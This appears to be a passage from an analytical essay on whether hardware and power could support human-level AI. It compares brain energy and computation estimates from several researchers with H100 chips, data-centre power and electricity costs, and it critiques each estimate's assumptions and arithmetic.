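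Stiefel and Coggan's result depends almost entirely on f, which they derive from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons of cortex took 270 kilowatts and ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. A mouse brain has ten times as many neurons, and a human brain has a thousand times as many as a mouse brain, so simulating a human brain at that speed would take 2.7 gigawatts. They state this as 9 × 10^8 times the brain's 12 watts. They then multiply by 30,000 to bring the simulation up to natural speed, which gives f = 2.7 × 10^13.

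For an ASI that has to beat only one human brain (G = 1), the equation gives 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Stiefel and Coggan regard this case as very optimistic. For their best guess, they set G to eight billion, the population of the Earth, and get 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the sun's output.

#### From one brain to eight billion

Stiefel and Coggan justify scaling up from one brain to a whole population by pointing out that groups solve problems no individual could. They reason that a machine must therefore outdo all human brains together to outdo humanity. They admit that ability does not grow in proportion to the number of people, yet the equation multiplies by all eight billion. Those brains also duplicate much of each other's work, since each person has to see, keep their balance and learn a language separately. The multiplication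 is unnecessary for an AGI, which has to match only one human.

#### What the factor f measures

The brain's 12 watts have no effect on the result, because they enter the equation once as E_brain and once as the divisor in f, and so cancel. The result is the power needed to run a Blue Brain simulation of a human brain at natural speed, multiplied by G and s. The equation therefore reflects only one way of programming a computer, and it applies to intelligent machines in general only if they have to be programmed that way.

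Stiefel and Coggan hold that equal intelligence requires equally complex computation, or nearly so, however a machine carries it out. They do not accept that clever code can provide "shortcuts". They consider f an underestimate because the simulation leaves out many processes in which neurons handle information, such as chemical signals that change how whole groups of cells respond. They allow that a machine that reproduced what neurons do, without the precise biology, might be a thousand times as efficient, but say this would reduce the problem, not solve it.

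That is true of eight billion brains but not clearly of one, especially since the division that produced f is wrong. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the figure they used. The table changes one assumption at a time, keeping the changes from the rows above.

| Assumption | Power |
|---|---|
| Eight billion brains, beaten threefold | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
| One brain, beaten threefold | 9.7 × 10^14 W |
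| The division corrected | 2.4 × 10^14 W |
| One brain matched, not beaten | 8.1 × 10^13 W |
| A thousandfold saving from leaving out biological detail | 8.1 × 10^10 W |
| Arithmetic at the efficiency of an H100 | 3 × 10^8 W |

The fifth row's 81 gigawatts is a huge amount of power for one mind, but only about 7% of American generating capacity. The last row is more speculative. The Blue Brain supercomputer performed about 5 billion operations per joule, and an H100 performs 1.4 trillion, though at a precision that may not be good enough for modelling neurons. If it is, one human-level mind would need 300 megawatts. H100s would need a similar amount of power to perform the number of operations that Sandberg inferred from Krauss, though the two calculations have only the chip in common.

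#### Testing the equation on working systems

Based on the Blue Brain figures, simulating 10 million neurons at natural speed would take 8.1 gigawatts. That is about 800 watts per neuron, slightly more than one H100 draws at full power.

*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 44 gigawatts for the power drawn by AI work in the world's data centres. At 800 watts per neuron, that would run the equivalent of about half a mouse brain. Yet more than a billion people now use the same hardware to write, translate and program.

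A model that runs on a single chip provides a clearer test, because its abilities don't have to be divided among many chips. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that Dettmers and a few colleagues trained to find and fix faults in software. When specialised on one organisation's code, it performed as well there as the larger model that had generated its training data. At 16 bits per parameter it takes up 64 gigabytes and fits in one H100, so a single chip can repair computer programs, which no single neuron or small cluster of neurons can do.

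Stiefel and Coggan would not count this as a refutation. They excluded success in limited domains from the start, naming maze navigation and text production, and they require the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. That is a reasonable definition of human-level intelligence, but f still fails as a general conversion rate between watts and mental work, because it is wrong by many orders of magnitude wherever anyone can check it. For the equation to hold for an AGI, the remaining abilities would have to require vastly more power than the ones computers already have.

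### How many parameters would a mind need?

The largest neural networks have about 10^12 parameters, while a human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses. Wright and colleagues add that neurons behave in much more complicated ways than the units of an artificial network, so a single synapse may correspond to many parameters. They think it reasonable to suppose that human-level intelligence needs 10^15 parameters, or perhaps 10^18 or 10^21.

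They give this as one reason to develop a new kind of hardware, in which engineers build a finished network permanently into a physical object, such as a block of patterned glass that computes as light passes through it. They argue that conventional computers cannot handle 10^18 parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would fill about 250 square metres of the densest flash memory, and reading them once at a terabit per second would take 90 days.

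The 90-day figure is misleading because a single H100 reads its memory 26 times as fast as that figure assumes, and many chips can read in parallel. If enough H100s hold a model between them, each reads its share in 24 milliseconds, so a larger model requires more chips rather than more time.

| Parameters | Memory at one byte each | H100s needed to hold them | Power of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
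| 10^12 | 1 terabyte | 13 | 9 kW |
| 10^15 | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 9 MW |
| 10^18 | 1 exabyte | 12.5 million | 9 GW |
| 10^21 | 1 zettabyte | 12.5 billion | 9 TW |

So a size of 10^15 parameters would not rule out running an AGI on existing hardware, at least in a data centre, although the links between the chips would slow it down. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, an engineer who works on AI chips reached a similar conclusion for about 7 × 10^13 synapses. He estimated that it would take 960 of Nvidia's A100 chips and about $50 million in all, "a drop in the bucket" for an AI company. A model with 10^18 parameters would use a fifth of the power that now goes to AI worldwide, and one with 10^21 would need Krauss's 10 terawatts.

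The pessimists' case is much stronger for training. Meta trained its Llama 4 Behemoth model on more than 30 trillion tokens, according to an announcement quoted by Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a network that used all of its 10^15 parameters for every token would need 1.8 × 10^29 operations to train on the same text. At the speed per chip that Meta reported, 100,000 H100s would take almost 150 years. Networks that use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token would need far fewer operations, but even a hundredfold reduction would leave about a year and a half of training. Wright and colleagues concede that nobody would adopt hardware for such models unless there were a way to train them.

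This matters only if a mind needs that many parameters, and Wright and colleagues do not claim to know whether it does. Their argument has two doubtful steps. The first is using the number of synapses to estimate how many parameters a machine would need. Byrnes doubts this, and in the comments on his post he guesses that synapse counts overstate the brain's capacity by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. He cites a model in which about ten neighbouring synapses act together as one connection, and thinks several neighbouring groups of neurons may further duplicate that connection. Cannell, who disagrees with Byrnes about memory, also thinks a network can do the brain's work with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. In his view, language models and the brain's language areas perform mostly the same computation, and the brain uses a larger, sparser circuit because that saves energy.

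The second step multiplies the number of synapses by between ten and ten million to allow for the complexity of neurons. Wright and colleagues give no calculation to support this factor, and its upper end seems to reflect little more than the fact that nobody knows the right figure.

Parameter counts seem to be a loose guide to ability in current models. When Dettmers began working on programming agents, he used a model with 8 billion parameters that solved almost none of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports. The model kept misspelling the names of functions it tried to look up. Without adding any parameters, he raised its score to 7% by correcting these names automatically, to 14% by repairing its unfinished commands, and to 24% through similar changes. GPT-4o, a leading model from OpenAI, scored about 25% with the tools of the time.

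On the other hand, developers keep making their largest models larger, which suggests that size still improves performance. They rarely publish parameter counts, but Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expected flagship models with tens of trillions of parameters around the end of 2026. That would be ten times as many as their predecessors had, but still fewer than the number of synapses in a brain. No one yet knows whether a model of this size could do everything a person can, but models with a hundredth as many parameters as a brain has synapses already do far more than a hundredth of the mental work people do at a desk.

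### Dettmers's estimate of 2015

Tim Dettmers, whose programming agents do so well on modest hardware, has argued for more than a decade that hardware will keep AGI out of reach. In *The Brain vs Deep Learning* (2015), a long blog post, Dettmers estimated that a brain performs at least 10^21 FLOP/s. He thought that earlier estimates had treated neurons as far too simple. Dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives its inputs, can produce small spikes of their own, and experiments published in 2013 had shown that these help to process information. He therefore modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, the kind that recognises images by passing filters over them, and multiplied:

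8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 spikes per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (250 dendritic branches × 5 time steps) ≈ 1.1 × 10^21.

Dettmers called this a lower bound, since it leaves out the proteins and genes by which a neuron also adjusts its behaviour. The fastest supercomputer at the time, China's Tianhe-2, reached 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s on a benchmark that resembles practical work. Getting from there to 10^21 would take 21 doublings, which would be complete by 2037 at the pace of Moore's law, by 2053 at the average pace of the previous 60 years, and by 2078 if each doubling took three years. Given what he had left out, he thought a date after 2100 quite possible.

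In *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* (2021), Byrnes criticised Dettmers's formula for multiplying every synapse by every branch of the neuron, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A simulation could work out what happens at the synapses, then pass a summary to the branches, so the two numbers should be added, not multiplied. A program could also keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it, instead of combining five past moments at the synapse with five at the branch. Most synapses are also silent in any short interval, which lowers the figure by another factor of about ten. (The reduction may be larger, because Dettmers assumes 200 spikes a second and the brain's energy supply allows about one.) In total, Byrnes's corrections made the figure about 50,000 times lower. He stressed that he was criticising the number and not offering an estimate of his own,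 and in December 2025 he wrote that he was more confident of the criticism than ever.

Even taken at face value, 10^21 FLOP/s is no longer far out of reach. A million H100s have that peak speed and draw 0.7 gigawatts, less than 2% of the power now devoted to AI. But peak speed overstates their performance on Dettmers's benchmark, which he chose because it penalises machines that cannot move data fast enough. On such tests, the chips run far below their peak.

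More fundamentally, he argues that engineers cannot expect to do the brain's work with less computation than the brain uses. Brain tissue needs so much energy that the number of neurons in each species closely matches what its diet can support, and humans could support theirs only after they learned to cook. Evolution should therefore have made the brain highly efficient. He wrote that no one can disprove the claim that programmers will find a more efficient method, which makes the claim of little use.

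This argument misplaces the burden of proof, at least when it is used to predict that AGI will not arrive. As one reader of Byrnes's reply pointed out, the computation needed to simulate a brain is an upper bound on what human-level AI requires. To rule AGI out, Dettmers needs a lower bound that covers every possible program. The reader gave the example of convolution, the filtering operation in Dettmers's own model, which a brain might perform by brute force even though programmers know a much faster method. Evolutionary pressure to save energy is good evidence that neurons waste little of it, but weaker evidence that the brain's algorithm is efficient, because evolution was limited to what cells can do.

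### Have chips stopped improving?

About five years after the blog post, Dettmers went further, writing in a forum comment posted as tim_dettmers that AGI would be physically impossible on classical computers. He argued that transistors cannot be smaller than atoms, that a surface can give off only so much heat, and that signals cannot travel faster than light, which limits how large a cluster of chips can usefully grow. He thought hardware had about two orders of magnitude of improvement left. He saw quantum computers as the only possible way around these limits, though not a certain one.

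His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) no longer depends on an estimate of the brain. Dettmers argues that the performance per dollar of graphics processors peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements such as faster memory, matrix arithmetic units and, chiefly, cutting the precision of numbers from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. He sees no worthwhile gain from cutting it further. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack might help until 2026 or 2027. He also argues that each equal step of progress in AI takes exponentially more resources, which exponential improvement in chips used to offset. Without that improvement, he expected scaling up to remain physically feasible for one or two more years.

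If Dettmers is right about all of this, the hardware of the late 2020s is close to the best there will be. It doesn't follow that this hardware is too weak for AGI, because the essay never says how much computation an AGI would need. The 2015 post gave a figure of 10^21, but without such a figure we can't compare the limit on hardware with what AGI requires. His conclusion also depends partly on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He thinks robots will have little impact because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect, but that has no bearing on an AGI that only has to match people at cognitive tasks. He does think well of present AI, and wrote in January 2026 that agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text.

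Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, answered a week later that the industry wastes most of its hardware's capacity. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic that their chips could perform, and inference often uses less than 10%. He also argues that existing models are a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older chips and clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips had yet to produce a model. Meta's announcement supports the 20% figure, as its Llama 4 run achieved 390 trillion operations a second on each H100, a fifth of what that chip can do at 8 bits.

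Using every operation would therefore speed up training by a factor of five at most. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports measured speedups on newer chips of a further 1.9 times in training and 3 times in inference from moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, with little loss of accuracy in the finished model. Together, the two changes could speed up training by a factor of nearly ten, which fits Fu's claim that better use of the hardware would provide the next order of magnitude.

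Dettmers and Fu disagree about how much of this potential gain can be achieved, a question they took up again in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu thinks better software can put idle arithmetic units to use. Dettmers thinks chips are limited by data movement, in which case many of those units are idle because data can't reach them in time. He lists 4-bit arithmetic as the last of the one-time gains, so the two agree about the next step and differ only about what comes after it. A tenfold gain would matter a great deal if an AGI's needs are within a factor of ten of what a data centre can already deliver, but it would make no difference if Krauss or Stiefel and Coggan are right about the size of the gap.

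## The view that brain comparisons settle little

A third group thinks optimists and pessimists are both wrong to use the brain to measure what a machine would need. The brain achieves general intelligence on 20 watts, so the least power that any possible system needs is 20 watts or less. But a chip is built differently and runs a different program, so the least power that chips need could be a thousand times higher or lower than the brain's.

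### One task at several levels

Sandberg rejects the assumption that a person and a machine use the same amount of energy for the same mental task. Even a machine that imitates neurons can save energy by leaving out detail. A standard model of the electrical currents in a neuron takes about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond, while a simpler one by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13. Hardware built for a single kind of calculation can cut energy use by another factor of ten to a hundred.

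Sandberg gives more weight to the level at which a system represents the task. A computer sorts or adds up a thousand numbers in microseconds, whereas a person needs about an hour, during which the brain uses 72,000 joules. A 100-watt processor that takes 100 microseconds uses a hundredth of a joule, or one seven-millionth as much. The gap arises because people sort by conscious, general-purpose thought, which represents each number in a roundabout way and takes seconds for each action, while the computer works only on a compact representation of the numbers. Slow neurons don't explain it, since Sandberg has no doubt that biological neurons could be connected to sort a list quickly.

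If the energy a task requires depends so heavily on how the task is represented, then counting the spikes in a thinking brain does not establish how much energy a machine would need for the same thought. A machine might have to compute only the higher-level steps and could skip the billions of neural firings beneath them. But it might also lack some trick that brain tissue performs with little energy. Sandberg therefore calls the brain's energy use "merely a proof of existence" and allows that other systems could be far more or far less efficient.

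Sorting favours the machine, since people never evolved to be good at it. Nobody has shown that planning a research project can be reduced to a similarly compact form. Sandberg also gives cases closer to what people do well, such as a network that by 2016 could learn to recognise objects in a week, when a baby takes many months. He grants that these are small domains, and the baby learns much else in that time. His examples show that there is no fixed ratio between the energy a brain uses and the energy a machine uses, but they don't establish the ratio for general intelligence.

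Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, expresses the same dependence as a formula. For a system that reaches an intelligence score I over a time τ, the power P must satisfy

P ≥ c × F × I / (α × τ),

where c is the Landauer limit, F is how many times more bits the hardware erases than the task requires, and α is the most intelligence the algorithm yields per necessary erasure. A brain and a chip can differ in both F and α. Measuring the brain's power puts a ceiling on its own ratio of F to α and leaves the chip's ratio unknown. Perrier assumes that intelligence requires erasing bits, and concedes that it is unclear how far this approach generalises.

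Sandberg tried to derive a minimum power for the brain's computation from physics, but the result is too low to rule out any machine that anyone wants to build. The estimate uses simulations in which a network of simple neurons loses about one bit of information per spike. At one spike per neuron per second, a brain would lose 10^11 bits a second, for which the Landauer limit requires only about 10^-10 watts. The real brain uses a hundred billion times more.

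Thagard argues in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* that real information processing takes energy, and that the amount depends on the material. He is objecting to a different part of the argument: many people think AI is feasible because thinking doesn't depend on any particular material. His objection weakens the case for hardware sufficiency but does little to weaken Sandberg's position, since Sandberg already accepts that the machine might be far less efficient. Whether the difference in energy use makes AI infeasible depends on how large it is, which can't be worked out from the general principle.

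### Birds and aeroplanes

People who hold the third view often point to flight, where engineers succeeded without matching the efficiency of birds. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), by the AI forecaster Kokotajlo, presents this argument as a debate between two invented characters. Shorty expects powerful AI within a few years of when people can train a network the size of a human brain for the length of a human lifetime. Longs objects that nobody knows how brains learn from less data than artificial networks do. Kokotajlo then moves the debate to the late 1800s. Shorty now expects flying machines soon after engines match bird muscle in power per unit of weight, and Longs objects that nobody knows how birds soar for long distances without flapping. Shorty would have been right about flight, since data that Kokotajlo and an assistant collected on historical engines showed that engines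 matched bird muscle at about the time of the Wright brothers' first flights.

His explanation bears directly on Dettmers's argument that evolution made the brain too efficient for engineers to beat. Even if powerful AI required only a crude network ten times the size of a brain, evolution would still have produced a compact and intricate brain, because one ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would have trouble fitting through the birth canal. Evolution also tests refinements on millions of individuals in any case, so it can produce clever designs with little extra difficulty. The brain would therefore be just as efficient whether or not a simple, wasteful alternative existed. Even if Dettmers is right about the brain's efficiency, the wasteful design could still work for anyone willing to pay for the power.

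According to Kokotajlo, an appeal to the brain's efficiency must also show that AI requires that efficiency and that engineers are unlikely to achieve it soon after their networks reach the right size and training time. He thinks someone could make a decent case of this kind about learning from few examples, though the version he sketched did not persuade him.

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) provides figures for testing the analogy. It compares two animals and ten machines on two measures. A selection, using the middle estimates where there is a range, looks like this:

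| Flyer | Mass × distance per joule (kg·m) | Distance per kilojoule (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft | 112 | 1,490 |

The Wright Flyer flew even though, on the first measure, it was only about a fiftieth as efficient as an albatross. A machine that used a kilowatt to do the work of one brain would be at the same disadvantage. A modern 747 is still less efficient than an albatross, but it carries hundreds of people across an ocean faster than any bird can fly.

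Whether flying machines or animals are more efficient depends on the measure. The best machine is 50 times as efficient as the best animal if the measure includes both mass and distance, but the best animal is about 200 times as efficient if it includes only distance. The result also depends on the Zephyr, which AI Impacts added in 2022. Without it, animals are more efficient on both measures. The group regards the results as weak evidence, partly because none of these flyers was designed or evolved solely to do well on either measure.

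Shorty's forecast relied on a biological comparison, so Kokotajlo's example doesn't show that all such comparisons are useless. Bird muscle was a good guide because an engine has to lift its own weight, which made power per unit of weight the critical quantity. AI has no comparable theory to identify the critical quantity. Kokotajlo's candidates are a network's size and its training time, but Yudkowsky rejects using the brain as a yardstick in this way. Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence and would like someone to check whether other inventions with a counterpart in nature followed the same pattern.

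The analogy also breaks down over what counts as success. A 747 counts as flying even though it can't land on a branch, so the builders of aeroplanes could leave out whatever was hard to copy from birds. But an AI that couldn't learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of instruction would, by definition, not be an AGI. Kokotajlo partly avoids this problem because he is forecasting "transformative" AI, which could remain worse than people at some things.

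Critics of brain-inspired computing liken it to gluing feathers to an aeroplane's wings. Olin-Ammentorp answers that carrier pigeons delivered small parcels for centuries, and no aircraft could take over that role until drones arrived. Today's AI resembles a 747 in that few individuals could afford to build one. He expects ideas from biology to be most useful outside data centres, in systems that have to adapt to unpredictable surroundings. The brain's 20 watts is a more relevant target for such systems, especially battery-powered ones, than for data centres.

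He also argues that flight differs from intelligence because people can still do everything that AI does, only more slowly and with less access to information. But at 200 words a minute and two tokens per word, a person would need more than 140,000 years to read the 30 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, so in practice no human could do a task that depends on having read that much.

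### What a kilowatt costs

On Kokotajlo's test, the brain's energy efficiency matters only if an AGI needs it, and a machine in a data centre needs it only if power is expensive or scarce. A machine drawing one kilowatt all year would use 8,760 kilowatt-hours. The Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) gives average American prices for August 2026 of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour for industrial customers and 14.47 cents for commercial ones. At those prices, the year's electricity would cost about $840 or $1,270.

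The median full-time worker in the United States earned $1,232 a week in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). That is about $64,000 a year. At the industrial price of electricity, a machine could draw 76 kilowatts, as much as 3,800 brains, before its electricity cost more than this worker's wages. Electricity would be prohibitively expensive only if the machine used vastly more power than a brain, as in Krauss's estimate, which puts the cost of running one mind at almost a billion dollars an hour.

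Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, however. The research group Epoch AI has modelled a typical American one with a gigawatt of computing equipment. The total cost, including chips, networking, buildings, cooling and staff, is $8,500 a year per kilowatt. The model's inputs for electricity price, cooling overhead and utilisation imply that electricity accounts for about $590 of that, or 7%. The total depends on how long the equipment lasts. It would be about $13,000 per kilowatt if operators replaced the equipment after three years, and $7,000 if they kept it for seven.

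A one-kilowatt AGI would still cost much less than the median worker, but by a far smaller margin than electricity costs alone suggest. The two break even at 7.5 kilowatts on full costs, compared with 76 kilowatts on electricity alone. This comparison understates the machine's advantage, since it can work around the clock while a person works about forty hours a week. At 300 megawatts, the most favourable version of Stiefel and Coggan's estimate, a single AGI would cost about $2.6 billion a year. Under the wage reading of hardware sufficiency, power use therefore matters mainly as an indication of how much equipment an AGI needs.

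Even if power is cheap for one machine, there may not be enough for a hundred million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 122 million full-time workers in the United States. One kilowatt for each of them would take 122 gigawatts, about the average consumption of all American industry in 2025. Ostrovsky puts that consumption at 120 gigawatts in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. If the machines ran around the clock, about a quarter as many could cover the same hours on about 29 gigawatts. That is roughly the 30 gigawatts Epoch AI estimates all the AI chips sold by 2025 would need.

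Giving every person on Earth a one-kilowatt assistant that runs continuously would be much harder, because it would take 8 terawatts, more than twice the world's average electricity supply. According to Our World in Data, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, which implies an average supply of 3.7 terawatts. At the brain's 20 watts, the same assistants would need only 160 gigawatts. So the brain's efficiency is little help in judging whether the first AGI is affordable, but it does indicate how much room there would be for better hardware once people wanted billions of copies.

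Ostrovsky expects power supply in the United States to keep up for now. Grid connections have delayed new data centres, but companies that can afford the chips can usually afford power too, and some have installed their own gas turbines. xAI brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days. If present trends continue, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down when demand peaks, could free 76 gigawatts of existing grid capacity, though Ostrovsky notes that operators would already be doing this if it were easy. Demand for power also doesn't have to rise in step with the use of AI. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, which adds AI computing to a long-term model of energy and the economy, finds that the outcome in the United States depends on how fast efficiency improves and how strongly demand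 responds.

### What the lightbulb comparison leaves out

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two measures of efficiency, both in bits per joule. The first is how much a system learns about its surroundings, and the second is how much control its actions give it over what it later observes. They hold that such figures are comparable only if whoever reports them states the conventions used, including which energy flows are counted, whether the figure covers total energy or only the increase above a baseline, how long the measurement lasts, how fast the system works, and how the bits were estimated.

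A figure for bits stored per joule can be meaningless if it omits some of the energy used. Suppose someone gives a machine blank memory and doesn't count the energy used to blank it. If the machine copies information into that memory slowly and reversibly, it can in principle store any number of bits while releasing as little heat as one likes. Its bits per joule then have no upper limit, but only because the figure omits the energy used to prepare the memory.

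In their own introduction, Takahashi and Hayashi call the brain orders of magnitude more efficient than AI because it runs on 20 watts, but they state none of these conventions. Specifying only the first two changes the answer considerably, even for a single H100. The table uses Epoch AI's allowance of 2.5 times a chip's rated power to cover servers, networking and cooling.

| What counts | Person | H100 | Ratio |
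|---|---|---|---|
| Brain alone, chip alone | 20 W | 700 W | 35 |
| Whole body, chip with its supporting equipment | 100 W | 1,750 W | 18 |
| Brain alone, chip with its supporting equipment | 20 W | 1,750 W | 88 |
| Extra power for concentrated thought, chip with its supporting equipment | 1 W | 1,750 W | 1,750 |

Only the first two rows use equivalent boundaries for the person and the machine. The last two use a narrow boundary for the person and a wide one for the machine, an easy mistake when the figures come from different sources. None of the rows accounts for speed. If the chip serves 35 people at once, it draws 20 watts per person, the same as a brain.

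The comparison also depends on the period it covers. The 20-watt figure for an adult brain excludes the energy used during childhood, when the brain learned most of what it uses, and during the evolution that shaped it. The 700-watt figure for a chip likewise excludes the energy used to train the model it runs. A comparison that includes the model's training but not the person's upbringing again uses different boundaries for the two.

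Stating every convention behind a figure lets others check it, but the figure still depends on those conventions. Takahashi and Hayashi, for example, compare two language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, that learned from the same text. The larger one predicts new text better, saving 0.45 bits per token, or 4.5 × 10^8 bits over a test of a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more, so it saved about 0.1 bits per extra joule. A test ten times as long would have given a figure ten times as high. Comparing two models on the same test avoids this problem, but no one has a matching figure for a brain.

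The comparison also depends on the choice of tasks. Perrier's intelligence score is a weighted sum of a system's performance on a list of tasks, and whoever draws up the list sets the weights. An ordinary processor beats the brain by a factor of millions if sorting numbers counts for a lot. If the list includes a cognitive task that no existing machine can do, there is no machine energy figure for that task to compare with the brain's.

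## How many operations per second the brain performs

To convert the brain's 20 watts into a hardware requirement, we need to know how much computing the brain does. Estimates range from Moravec's 10^14 operations per second to Dettmers's 10^21, with Madhavan's 10^18 in between.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to narrow this range. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. Someone could work out how many bricks would be enough to do the steel's job, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. It also makes little sense to ask how many bricks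 the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. Modelling everything is infeasible, since Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain's individual molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s. Carlsmith decides what to leave out by looking only at signals between cells. A process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore the rest.

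His count for the synapses is

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The spike rate comes from Lennie's energy calculation. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second, which would take more energy than the brain can supply. The lower figure of one FLOP per spike comes from the simplest account of a synapse, in which an arriving spike only adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. A program can reproduce this with one addition, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough. The upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for more complicated behavior. For instance, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

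This count includes a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. At one step per millisecond, that is 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, nearly all of them at synapses where no spike is arriving. Carlsmith regards these extra updates as an engineering problem that better hardware could avoid.

A model must also work out when each neuron fires. Neurons are at least a thousand times scarcer than synapses, but the program may have to check each one a thousand times a second, so the two costs turn out to be similar. Carlsmith compares several models, scaled up to 10^11 neurons:

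| Model of one neuron | Cost per neuron | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial networks | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model | 13 FLOP per millisecond | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model of the cell's electrical currents | 120 FLOP per 0.1 millisecond | about 10^17 |
| Seven-layer artificial network | about 10^7 FLOP per millisecond | about 10^21 |

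He thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is already more detailed than necessary, so he bases his upper figure on it. That again gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

Learning could require additional operations, and neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain does it. Most of the known candidates would add little computation. Training an artificial network by gradient descent, the usual method, takes about twice as much computation per step as running it. A rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on either side takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Growing new connections is too slow to matter much. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the small spines that carry synapses appear or disappear over two weeks. Some more elaborate learning methods would take vastly more computation, but Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses them.

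The brain also has signals that bypass ordinary synapses, such as chemicals that spread among many cells, electric fields, and messages from non-neuronal cells called glia. Carlsmith (2020) argues in a companion summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, that these add little to the brain's total computation because each is slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant to what the brain does than spikes at synapses. These signals can still be important for behaviour, even if they take few operations to compute.

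Simple models have worked well for a few circuits that researchers understand. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons in the stomach produce the rhythms that move its muscles, and Hodgkin-Huxley models reproduce these rhythms. In locusts, a neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions seems to multiply two quantities by adding their logarithms, and a program could multiply them directly.

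The worm *C. elegans* is a less encouraging case. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. This was mainly because researchers didn't know enough about what the individual neurons do, rather than because they lacked computing power. The same gap in knowledge is the main reason to doubt any claim about which details of a human brain a simulation can leave out.

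Other published estimates based on synapses and spikes range from about 10^12 to 10^17. They support Carlsmith's range less than they seem to, because nearly all of them multiply the same few quantities and would be wrong if that approach is wrong. People who expected to need more biological detail arrived at much higher figures. Participants at a 2007 workshop on simulating brains apparently agreed on a level of detail that would require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, though Carlsmith suspects that the choice of participants influenced this result.

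### Neurons that take a deep network to imitate

The last row of the table is based on evidence that one neuron does far more than add up its inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) fed random inputs to the synapses of a detailed simulation of a large cortical neuron, then trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers, each 128 channels wide. It scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage.

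The difficulty came mainly from NMDA receptors, which respond more strongly to an incoming signal when the membrane around them is already active. Inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite can therefore have much more effect than the same inputs spread out. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

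Carlsmith calculated how much computation the larger network needs. For each millisecond, the first layer performs 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiplications, each with an addition, and the other six layers perform 3.4 million in total. Rounded up, that is 10 million per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for a single neuron, counting multiplications and additions separately. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his main range.

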